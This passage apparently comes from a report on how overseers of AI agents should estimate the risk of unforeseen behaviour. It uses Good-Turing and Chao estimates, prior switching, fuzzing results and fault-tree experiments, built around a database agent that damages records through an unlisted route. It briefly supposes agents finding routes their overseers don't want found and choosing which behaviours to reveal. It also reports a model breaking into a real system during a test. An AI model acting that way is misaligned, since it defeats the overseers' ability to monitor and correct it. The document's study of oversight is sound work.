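Apart from such cases, Pettigrew treats when someone is no longer bound by a prior as a question of psychology, not rationality. That leaves a serious gap for anyone who supervises overseers, because two overseers could read the same logs and, without either breaking a rule, one could start again with a new prior while the other kept most of the old credences.

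### A trigger for switching priors

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010) specifies when an agent reconsiders her prior. The agent has several priors in mind and some confidence in each, but acts only on the one she trusts most. If that prior gave the news a probability above a fixed threshold, she conditionalises as usual. Otherwise, she updates her confidence in every prior and switches to the one she now trusts most.

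Suppose an overseer has 80% confidence in a prior that puts the risk of harm at 2% per run, and 20% in one that puts it at 10%. The overseer uses only the favoured prior, and reconsiders if something happens that it gave a probability below 5%. Then a run destroys records, a harm to which the favoured prior gave a probability of only 2%. Multiplying confidence by the chance of harm gives 0.016 for the first prior and 0.020 for the second, so the overseer switches to the second and the risk estimate jumps from 2% to 10%. An overseer who averaged the two priors would have moved from 3.6% to 6.4%. Ortoleva defends using one prior at a time as realistic when considering many models takes a lot of effort, but the result is a sudden jump that the evidence alone doesn't justify.

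Schipper's note, in which the agent doubts her own prior, adapts this model to new ideas. Ortoleva's agent reconsiders only after receiving information, whereas Schipper's does so as soon as she hears of a new possibility. Schipper needs no probability threshold, because the agent had assigned no probability to an event she had never thought of. The set of priors also changes, since she has to extend each one to the longer list of possibilities.

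This is a more disciplined form of rebuilding, because the agent always ends up with an extension of a prior she already had. But his example showed that a slight doubt can make her switch priors simply because she can think of many ways to extend her favoured prior and only one way to extend its rival, which is a poor reason to change a risk estimate.

Some evidence suggests that people switch models selectively. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants did not systematically depart from the old odds when the new world contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their whole model. For the database overseer, a recent update to the agent would be a reason to suspect a change of regime.

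### Convenient priors, hindsight and missing records

An overseer who is free to choose a new prior may choose one that gives the result they want. Suppose company policy forbids unattended runs when the risk is above 2.5%. The overseer could adopt a prior for N's harm rate worth 200 imaginary runs, 4 of them harmful, on the grounds that N is probably about as safe as the old procedure. Adding the 6 real harms in 30 runs gives 10 in 230, or 4.3%. The total risk is then 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.043, or 2.4%, which is under the limit, so the agent keeps running.

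Bad faith would be hard to detect from the result. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) argues that people can rationally keep a belief despite contrary evidence if they can use extra hypotheses to explain that evidence. The overseer might attribute the six damaged tables to a faulty backup server that staff have since replaced, and might be right.

Ortoleva's model requires that exactly one prior always be best given the evidence, because otherwise the model could fit any sequence of beliefs. It also rules out circular switching, in which successive pieces of news lead an agent through different beliefs and back to her original ones. These restrictions suggest a safeguard. Before anyone opens the logs, overseers could write down their candidate priors, their confidence in each, and what would make them switch. An overseer who has already seen the logs can at least report how the estimate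 varies across several priors, here from 2.4% to 4.6%.

Frequent switching also reduces accuracy. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow goes from 0.2 to 0.6 without any new evidence. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, your total is 0.80 if it rains and 0.40 if it doesn't. Holding 0.4 throughout would have given lower totals, 0.72 and 0.32. Pettigrew replies that by the time you reconsider, you can no longer change your earlier credence, so the comparison is irrelevant. But he grants that someone choosing the whole series in advance shouldn't choose one that switches. A regulator writing a procedure for years of estimates is close to that position and has reason to limit when overseers may start again. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) shows, however, that people who almost always conditionalise, and only rarely replace a model that has failed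 a test, risk only small sure losses.

Hindsight can distort how the overseer rereads the evidence. After run 301 the overseer knew what to look for, and checked the 30 tables made by N for hidden damage but not the other 240 safe passes. If five of those 240 also had hidden damage, the estimate would be 17 in 300, or 5.7%, and N would look less exceptional. A better procedure is to apply the same check to every run, or to a random sample of each kind, without telling the people judging the damage which route the agent took.

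Sometimes the necessary records don't exist. Suppose staff had deleted the backups for 10 of the 30 runs that used N, and the 6 known cases of damage were among the other 20. Between 0 and 10 of the runs without backups could have done harm, so the estimate would lie between 4.0% and 7.3%. The overseer should report that range instead of assuming that those 10 runs resemble the other 20.

A complete record can also mislead if all the evidence in it would look the same whether or not the belief were true. *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of an imaginary tribe that prays every morning to make the sun rise. The tribe has never missed a day, so every sunrise fits its theory. An overseer who only counted records would have a similar problem, because a table with the right number of out-of-date records would pass the check every night. Rereading the counts wouldn't help, so the overseer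 would need a different test. Even with good logs, the overseer can search only for routes that somebody has already thought of.

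## Fourth position: count the surprise as evidence of how much is still missing

The overseer learns about N from run 301, and also learns that a list drawn up by competent people was too short. On the fourth position, the omission should also change the risk estimate, because whatever made those people miss N has probably made them miss other routes.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a similar argument about science in 2001 and 2006, calling it a "new induction". He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted, so today's scientists are probably overlooking such theories too. An older argument, the pessimistic induction, starts from the many successful theories that turned out to be false, whereas Stanford's starts from how often theorists overlook alternatives. Some critics see no real difference between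 the two arguments, but the difference matters to an overseer because a new AI system may have little in common with the last one, while the people listing what it might do are often the same.

Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford’s New Induction over the History of Science*, objects that the argument proves too much. Philosophers have also overlooked objections to their own theories, so by the same reasoning Stanford's followers shouldn't believe their own view of science. This is a problem for anyone who concludes that we should believe no current theory, but an overseer needs only the weaker conclusion that a list like this one is probably missing something.

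Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, reach that conclusion with a formal model. In their games, under the standard logical interpretations, a player cannot believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. They argue that she can still have inductive support for the idea, from her own past experience and from seeing how limited other people's awareness is. The overseer has both kinds of support, because the overseer was unaware of N last week and knows colleagues elsewhere who still are.

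### Does one discovery mean that more will follow?

Finding N also leaves one fewer route to find. If the overseer had known that there were exactly three hidden routes, two would now remain. The expected number still hidden can rise only if the overseer was unsure how many there were.

Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that there are three or thirty hidden routes, and each has a 1% chance of turning up in a given month. The chance that exactly one turns up is about 3% if there are three and 22% if there are thirty. After a month with one discovery, the overseer's credence that there were thirty is therefore about 0.88, and the expected number still hidden has risen from 16.5 to about 26.

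The same reasoning works in reverse when people search and find nothing. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger ask in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) when scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory confirms that theory. If there are few alternatives, scientists are more likely to find none and the theory is more likely to be right, so the failure can count in its favour. But scientists may also fail because the problem is hard. The original proof assumed that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general result without that assumption. How much the failure confirms the theory still depends on the priors. Dawid argues in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that a successful research field can plausibly supply priors that make the confirmation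 significant.

For an overseer, the value of a fruitless search depends on how good the search was. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, give a precise condition. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. Their agent knows only some of its possible actions, and can spend a turn exploring in the hope of discovering another. Let D(t) be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that one action remains hidden and all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that the action stays hidden through t attempts is then

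(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t)).

If the sum D(1) + D(2) + … grows without limit, this product shrinks to zero. An explorer that keeps trying long enough can then make its probability of finding every useful action as close to 1 as one likes, and can learn to act almost as well as if it had known them all from the start. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there is always some chance that the explorer will never find the action.

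The table applies this to testers looking for one more route. The last column assumes the overseer began with even odds that one existed.

| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Chance that a hidden route survives 19 attempts | The same, however long they search | Credence that there is no hidden route, after 19 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/20 | 38% | falls to 0 | 0.73 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 5% | falls to 0 | 0.95 |
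| 1/(t + 1)² | 52.5% | never falls below 50% | 0.66 |

The third row might describe testers who keep trying variations on the same few tricks. Even if they went on forever and found nothing, the overseer's credence that there was no hidden route would never exceed two-thirds. The theorem also applies to the AI agent's own exploration. If the agent samples uniformly at random from a finite set of possible actions, its chance of success on each try is constant, so it will eventually find every useful route, including any the overseer doesn't want it to find.

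### Estimating the missing mass

The overseer can also use the behaviours that have hardly ever occurred to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds of behaviour that nobody has yet observed. The standard estimate comes from wartime codebreaking. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Alan Turing and the Enigma machine, and Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

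Suppose reviewers re-sort the 300 logged runs by the exact sequence of steps the agent took, which splits both the in-place merge and N into finer kinds. They find 40 kinds. Twelve appear once, six appear twice, and the rest more often. The Good-Turing estimate takes three steps to calculate.

1. If a kind has probability p on each run, the chance that it has not appeared after n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds gives the expected missing mass after n runs.
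2. The chance that the kind appears exactly once in n runs is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n runs could be the one. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that appear once, written f₁.
3. Dividing that number by n leaves the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 runs.

The estimate is therefore f₁/n, which here is 12/300, or 4%. *Forking* (2026) applies the same identity to the ways a text can continue. The one-run mismatch in step 3 hardly matters because it changes the expected value by at most 1/n.

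You can also see informally why this works. If you remove one run from the log, its kind will be missing from the other 299 only if it is one of the 12 runs that are the only ones of their kind. So 299 runs fail to cover the remaining one in 12 of the 300 cases, or 4% of the time.

Run 301 barely changes this number. If its sequence of steps was new, 13 kinds have now appeared only once in 301 runs, or 4.3%. The surprise matters more because reviewers responded to it by rechecking logs that staff had sorted too coarsely.

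The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate how many kinds are unseen. With f₂ for the number of kinds that appear twice, her 1984 formula is

unseen kinds ≥ (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂) = 299/300 × 144/12 ≈ 12.

The formula follows from assuming that S rare kinds are equally likely and that each appears λ times on average in a log this long. Roughly Se^(−λ) kinds will then not appear at all, Sλe^(−λ) will appear once, and Sλ²e^(−λ)/2 will appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some kinds are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen kinds is larger than this, so the formula gives a lower bound. The overseer's list of 40 should therefore have at least about 52 entries, and the unseen ones have an average probability of at most about 1 in 300.

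A third calculation applies to an event that the overseer has thought of but never seen, such as the agent deleting the backups. If the event has probability p in each run, the chance of 300 runs without it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. So after 300 clean runs, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the agent deletes backups in no more than 1% of runs. If the agent runs every night, that could still mean three or four deletions a year. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after n clean runs, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

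The 4% itself is quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds however probability is spread over the kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from n independent runs is off by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 300 runs and 95% confidence, this is 0.30, so the missing mass could be as high as 34%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take more than 250,000 runs. The guarantee is pessimistic because it has to cover every case. A common large-sample approximation gives a range of 0.8% to 7.2%.

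### From missing mass to risk

The reassessed logs put the risk of harm at 4.0%, from 12 harmful runs in 300. (These are not the 12 one-off kinds, and the matching numbers are a coincidence.) Suppose 4.0% is the risk from behaviour of the kinds already seen, and unseen behaviour does harm a fifth of the time, as N did. Then

risk = 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0464,

and the overseer reports about 4.6%. With a missing mass between 0.8% and 7.2%, the figure would be between 4.1% and 5.2%. At the guarantee's upper limit of 34% it would be 9.4%.

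This sum counts some harm twice if staff recognised every harm in the log. In a random sample, 12 harms in 300 runs (4.0%) would then estimate the whole risk, including the part from kinds that happened not to appear. The addition makes sense to the extent that people miss unfamiliar harm, as staff missed the six tables N had damaged. The 4.0% leaves out the next unlisted route's damage if nobody knows how to look for it.

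An overseer can also test the one-in-five figure. By the same reasoning as before, the number of harmful runs among the 12 one-off kinds, divided by 300, estimates the harmful part of the missing mass. Two such runs would give 0.7% and three would give 1%, compared with the 0.8% calculated above. With only 12 runs, an expert could examine each one closely, and the resulting estimate would be better grounded than a guess about "everything else", the catch-all of the second position.

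### How much each novelty should count

Good-Turing describes a log as a whole. In 1997 the statistician Sandy Zabell characterised a rule for updating after every run. He assumed that the order of the runs makes no difference, that the chance of something new depends only on how many runs and how many kinds there have been, and that the chance of a familiar kind depends only on the number of runs and how often that kind has appeared. After n runs and k kinds, the probabilities must then be

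- (αk + θ)/(n + θ) for a new kind, and
- (m − α)/(n + θ) for a kind that has appeared m times.

The number θ reflects how much novelty one expects at the outset. The number α, which is at least 0 and below 1, reflects how much each novelty raises the expectation of more. The oldest version, which Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, sets α to 0 and θ to 1. The table compares three choices of θ and α after 300 runs have revealed 40 kinds.

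| Rule | Chance that run 301 is new | Chance for run 302, if run 301 was new | Chance for run 302, if run 301 was familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan (α = 0, θ = 1) | 0.332% | 0.331% | 0.331% |
| α = 0, θ = 10 | 3.23% | 3.22% | 3.22% |
| α = 0.25, θ = 2.5 | 4.13% | 4.20% | 4.12% |

A surprise is evidence of more surprises only in the last row. In general, a novelty raises the chance of another when α is greater than the current chance of a novelty. An overseer can set α to 0, and so reject the fourth position, without inconsistency. But De Morgan's version would be hard to defend here, because 12 of the 300 runs were each the only one of its kind.

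*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) derives these rules from choices between bets. The decision maker cannot bet on particular novelties, because she has never thought of them, but she can bet that the next object will be new or that it will match the first one she drew. If her bets obey conditions like Zabell's, her beliefs must follow the formula, and we can infer her α and θ from her choices. Two bets are enough once we know how she values money. For instance, suppose she has drawn three objects and only the last two matched. We could ask how much a bet that the next object will be new is worth to her, and how much a bet that it will match the first.

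Schipper also proves that these rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism. In the last row of the table, for example, a kind that has appeared 30 times and one that has appeared 10 times have odds of 29.75 to 9.75 both before and after a novelty. The first and fourth positions are therefore compatible, and the fourth also specifies the credence in something new, which the first leaves open. A rule for novelties that the philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 does not satisfy reverse Bayesianism, because it changes the odds between familiar kinds whenever a new kind appears.

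The drawback is that the model leaves out what the novelties are like. As Schipper points out, the decision maker's beliefs are only about whether something new occurs, so nothing she discovers can overturn them. The database overseer may have been alarmed that the agent had permission to replace whole tables, but in this model that discovery has no more weight than an unusual file name.

### What software testers have learned

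Software testers have used these estimates mainly in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path through a program as a species and each input as a captured animal. If a week of fuzzing finds no crash, the probability that the next input reveals a bug is at most the probability that it takes a new path, because an input that revealed the first bug would also take a new path.

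In his example, a fuzzer called AFL tests an image-processing library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was a poor guide to this chance. At 24 hours AFL had found its latest path 31 seconds earlier, but the estimate implied a wait of about 15 minutes for the next one. An overseer who relaxes because nothing odd has happened since run 301 is relying on the same poor guide.

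The estimated number of paths was less stable. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392, so the second estimate was too low. The first was probably much too high, even though Chao's formula is meant to give a lower bound.

One reason may be that AFL doesn't draw its inputs independently. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that led somewhere interesting, so its chance of finding a given error increases as it goes. Böhme's first study found that the estimators performed reasonably well despite this. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the risk when the search is adaptive, and that an engineer who trusts them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the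 intended level of safety. This should worry an overseer whose agent learns from its own runs, or whose testers follow up on each discovery.

The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, consider tests in which one run can reveal many new things. In their illustration, the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of items seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing divides 1,021 by the 100 runs, which gives a "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the three runs that contain at least one such item and get 0.03. On real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's. The database overseer should likewise count a run with ten odd features as one strange run.

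### Forecasting what AI models have not yet done

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to AI models. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models to name 20 mathematical theorems and repeated the request 30,000 times. They removed invented theorems, merged different names for the same theorem, and used a smoothed version of Good-Turing to predict how many more would appear with a hundred times as many requests. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and the later ChatGPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, putting ChatGPT-4o ahead.

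The main finding is that models typically express 20–50% of what they know. The gap is smaller for theorems, where seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total. Extrapolating a hundredfold is also bold. Böhme notes that ecologists usually advise going no further than twice the sample size.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different gap. Developers may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. This probability can be far too small for the behaviour to show up in a single answer. They then use the ten queries with the highest probabilities to forecast how high the probability will get among many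 more queries.

The forecast relies on a pattern in how the highest probability rises with the number of queries. If p is the highest probability of the behaviour expected among n queries, −ln p falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000, so that −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving, p will be 0.1 among 10,000 queries and 0.32 among 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries, and seen at worst a 1% chance of the behaviour, could therefore predict that 100,000 user queries will probably include one that produces it about a third of the time.

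When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. They also forecast, with small average errors, how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. But they assumed that users would send the same sorts of queries as the testers and would not adapt to the model's answers. The method also requires a named behaviour to measure, so an overseer can use it to predict that a listed harm will occur at scale, but not to anticipate harms that nobody has listed.

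*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to estimate the total probability of conditions for which a machine-learning system has too little data, not just those for which it has none. This suits an overseer better, because an overseer who has seen the agent take a route twice knows that the route exists but still knows almost nothing about how often it does damage.

### Which runs count, and as what

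All these estimates treat past runs as a random sample from a system that stays the same, which may not be true of the database agent. If all 30 uses of N came in the last 60 runs, the agent behaved differently in the first 240. The overseer should then use only the last 60, and if 6 kinds appear only once among those, the estimated missing mass is 10% instead of 4%. Repairs also change the system. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, a 2026 paper on beta testing, describes a cycle in which users report failures and developers fix them, so each round tests a slightly different program. If an agent chooses which of its routes to reveal, its past runs are not a random sample.

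The estimates also depend on how reviewers sort the runs into kinds. If they treated every difference in timing as a new kind, all 300 runs would be unique and the estimated missing mass would be 100%. If they used only the three original labels, no kind would appear just once and the estimate would be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a milder form of this problem. Its software counts paraphrases of the same idea as separate items, which inflates the number seen only once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds.

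Small changes in sorting can matter a lot for the overseer too. Suppose a second reviewer decides that four of the 12 one-off kinds are really two kinds that each appeared twice. That leaves eight kinds seen once and eight seen twice. The missing mass falls from 4% to 2.7%, and Chao's estimate falls from 12 unseen kinds to 4. The reviewers should agree on the sorting rule before they count, and base it on differences that could affect whether a run does harm.

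## Can overseers judge how much their list leaves out?

An overseer with a new agent has no log of 300 runs to count, so someone has to judge how much the list leaves out. The second position requires that judgement to set its reserve, and the third requires a similar one to set its prior. Experiments suggest that people are fairly good at keeping old odds after a surprise but poor at judging how large the reserve should be.

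### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked college students to divide 100 failed attempts to start a car among their causes. One group of 93 saw a chart with six causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw charts that left out three of the six causes. The researchers told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

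Any cause missing from a chart belonged under "all other problems". Students with the full chart gave a total of 46.8% to the starting system, ignition, mischief and "all other problems". Students whose chart left out the first three should therefore have given 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave it 14.0%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes this as out of sight, out of mind.

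| Who judged | Causes removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and their benchmark comes from 13 other mechanics who saw the full chart. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people, but they did a little better than that suggests. Removing the three causes should have added 38 percentage points to the mechanics' last category, and they added about 16 points, or 41% of the right amount. Students with the same chart added 16% of the right amount. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a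 subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully.

The "right" shares are what other people judged when they saw the full chart, not rates at which real cars break down. So the experiment shows that answers depend heavily on the list, but not which answers were closest to the truth. A second study repeated the result and also found that people with a shortened chart thought a car less likely to fail to start at all. This is more worrying for an overseer, because it suggests that an incomplete list may lower the whole risk estimate.

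In the three groups, the last category got between 30% and 49% of what it should have. If the database overseer's 5% reserve were too small by the same factor, it should be between 10% and 17%. If one unforeseen event in five does harm, the risk estimate would then rise from 2.9% to between 3.8% and 5.0%. This result is a reason to try larger reserves, but it isn't a standard correction. The researchers had removed causes that accounted for about 40–50% of the failures, and nobody knows whether the same factor applies to a list that lacks one rare route.

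### Why the last category gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three explanations for why people underestimate unlisted causes: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and unlisted causes don't come to mind easily. Ambiguity means that people may be unsure which category a cause belongs to. For example, someone might count a faulty cable between the battery and the starter as a "battery" problem when it was meant to go under "starting system", a category missing from the chart. Credibility means that people may trust whoever drew the chart to have included the main causes.

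The explanations call for different remedies. Prompts might help people who can't think of other causes, while clearer definitions would help those who file causes in the wrong place. People also have some reason to trust the chart, since few would expect a chart of starting problems to omit the battery. An overseer who inherits a checklist from a developer could likewise assume that it includes the major items, and should ask how the developer compiled it.

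Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, gives a more general account. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which reflects how much evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out a vague description usually increases its support. Suppose "the agent damages the records somehow" has a support of 10 and "the records survive" has 90, so the judged probability of damage is 10%. The overseer then thinks of three ways it could happen: the agent overwrites the records, restores an old copy or deletes a table. If these have supports of 6, 5 and 4, the total is 15, and the probability rises to 15/105, or 14%, even though the overseer has learned nothing about the agent. Fischhoff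 and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when a chart showed it as two branches instead of one.

More detail is therefore not a reliable fix, because it raises estimates that were right as well as those that were too low. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who tells an audience how improbable each possible leak from a nuclear waste store is, and the audience leaves thinking that they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. After run 301, an overseer may well give N too much credence, because it is now vivid and specific, and still give too little to the routes that nobody has described.

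### Testing the old odds with urns

Becker and colleagues ran two experiments on reverse Bayesianism, the rule that discovering a new option leaves the odds among the old ones unchanged. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 and 36 marked with a prize of 190. They estimated the probability of each prize without being told how many balls there were of each kind. The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn, revealed that it contained a new prize of either 15 or 375, and emptied it into the first. The participants estimated all the probabilities again, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

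The experimenters had told 151 participants that the urn held only two prizes, and had warned the other 193 that new balls might arrive at any point. In both conditions, participants lowered their credence in both old prizes, and on average the ratio between them barely changed. The true ratio of 80s to 190s was 0.67, and the average change was at most 0.04 in each of the four groups. Only the group with the warning and the high prize showed a statistically significant departure from the rule, and its average change was under 0.01.

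Individual ratios varied more than the average. Only 68 of the 343 participants with usable ratios kept theirs exactly the same, and most of the others moved theirs slightly, some up and some down. So the odds of an overseer working alone may drift even if the average over many people would not. Averaging the odds of several overseers should remove some of that noise, but it won't fix an error they all share, such as too small a reserve.

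In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen and of "any other possible colour". None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change in the old odds after correction for multiple tests. But participants could press a button to refill their previous answers. The old odds stayed exactly the same in 43% of cases, and in nearly two-thirds of those the participant hadn't changed any of the old estimates.

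People who follow the rule can therefore be hard to tell from people who aren't paying attention. To deal with this problem, Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up with 241 participants. Participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the mix might change after the 30th, 20th or 10th draw, depending on the urn. Half also knew that any new mix would have five equally common colours. Becker and colleagues report that people eventually abandoned their old view when the mix could change, so inertia alone seems unlikely to explain the earlier results.

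Urns are also the easiest case for the rule. Adding new balls gives no information about the old ones, so even the rule's critics would keep the odds between the old ones the same. The experiments suggest that people can do this when they should. They don't show whether people can recognize cases like the surprise party, where a new possibility should change the odds between two old ones, because no participant faced such a case.

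### Leaving room for the next surprise

In the first urn experiment, the form had no line for unseen prizes, but participants could leave some probability unassigned because their estimates didn't have to add up to 100%. Of the 193 who had been warned about new balls, 6 did so before the second urn appeared and 27 did so afterwards. The question was about the prizes in the urn at that moment, so assigning the full 100% wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, an overseer shouldn't expect a general warning about the unforeseen to make people set aside probability for it.

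The second experiment did have a line for unseen colours. Participants' average credence in it started high and fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third still expected another colour after the 30th draw. Every colour made up at least 12 of the 100 marbles, so a given colour had only about a 2% chance of staying hidden for 30 draws. The participants couldn't have known this, but their answers show that people don't always put too little credence in the last category.

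Each new colour lowered the reserve by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the number of draws. Participants seem to have assumed that each discovery left fewer colours to find. Those who began with a four-colour urn also kept no larger a reserve for later urns than those who began with a two-colour urn. Both habits may be sensible when urns are unrelated, but they would be risky with AI agents, whose surprises can be a reason to enlarge the reserve.

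The experiment also showed signs of the effect that support theory predicts. When a new colour appeared, its credence and the remaining reserve added up to more than the old reserve. The total was 1.2 to 1.5 times the old reserve for the second colour and more than 2.2 times for the fourth. Becker and colleagues treat this mainly as a bias, because learning should matter less as draws accumulate.

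Some of this increase could be ordinary learning, though. Suppose someone reserves 13% for unseen colours based on 15 draws, and the next marble is a new colour. Counting it as one more observation raises the total for that colour and any still unseen to (0.13 × 15 + 1)/16, or about 18%, which is 1.4 times the old reserve. This ratio tends to be larger when the old reserve is smaller, so a rise in the ratio from the second colour to the fourth doesn't by itself prove a bias.

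### Do surprises make people more cautious?

A surprise could also change how much risk an overseer will accept, which is separate from how much risk there is. In *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion*, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015) had more than 500 people choose 32 times between a lottery and a sure payment. In the first 16 rounds, some participants didn't know all the possible outcomes or their probabilities. In the last 16, when everyone faced the same choices, those participants chose high-variance lotteries less often than the others.

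Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, found no such effect among 437 participants. Some of them faced a lottery that seemed to pay $14, $20 or $25 until a message headed "Surprise!" revealed that it could also pay $0 or $8. Ma and Schipper measured each person's attitude to the same fully described lottery before and after this stage. They call the result preliminary because they tested only one lottery.

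With the evidence divided, an overseer should record the risk estimate separately from the decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, an overseer who has only become more nervous may report a higher probability of harm. Hope could also lower the estimate. In the first urn experiment, participants warned about new balls asked a higher price for their chance of a prize, about 135–138 tokens instead of 110, which Becker and colleagues read as hope outweighing fear. But all the prizes were gains, and people often ask more for uncertain prospects when they are selling, whereas an overseer whose agent might destroy records faces a possible loss and isn't selling anything.

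### Getting better estimates

Once people know what happened, they tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. This hindsight bias is a particular problem for the third position, because it could lead the overseer to give N too high a prior. It could also make N look so obvious that the overseer treats its omission as a slip and overlooks the evidence that other routes are missing. This problem didn't arise in the urn experiments, because the participants had already stated their earlier credences.

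Bossaerts and Vizard (2026), in *Belief Repair After Neglected Events*, have registered an experiment that comes closer to the overseer's task. Participants see a series of clues and later get information that changes what those clues mean. The experiment is meant to test whether people reprocess the earlier clues or only adjust their current beliefs. The March 2026 registration sets a target of 80 usable participants and gives no results.

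Writing priors down in advance guards against convenient priors. It also guards against hindsight if overseers do it before the system runs and include the reserve. Training in probability helps too, but only partly. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. They gave odds above 50:1 for more than half of their answers, but answers given odds of 100:1 were right only 73% of the time. After a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, people gave extreme odds less often but were still overconfident.

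A track record that counts failures from every cause can also be a better starting point than a list. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues, and that figure includes failures from causes the engineers had never considered. An overseer with comparable figures for similar agents could subtract the risk due to listed causes and use the remainder to check the reserve. This works only if the other agents are similar and people noticed their failures.

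Professional evaluators probably have an advantage over students, as the mechanics did, but experts can still be overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers each gave a range for the height at which an embankment would fail, and each range was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of them did. These experiments didn't test people who evaluate AI systems. Evaluating AI systems is also harder than diagnosing a car, because the systems change and their possible failures are less familiar.

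An organisation can test its own reviewers by repeating the car experiment with its own records. Suppose it takes a list of known kinds of behaviour and removes several that together make up 12% of logged runs. It then gives the shortened list to reviewers who haven't seen the log. If they assign only 5% to "something not on this list", the organisation has evidence that their reserves are too small. It should try this with several omissions, since reviewers may notice one missing behaviour much more easily than another.

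## How AI systems have surprised their evaluators

AI systems have repeatedly surprised the people who test them, in many cases by scoring higher than expected on an existing scale. In other cases, a model did a familiar task by a method its testers hadn't considered, as with the cabin upgrade in the airline test. A few surprises involved a new kind of consequence, such as a break-in to a real computer system during a test.

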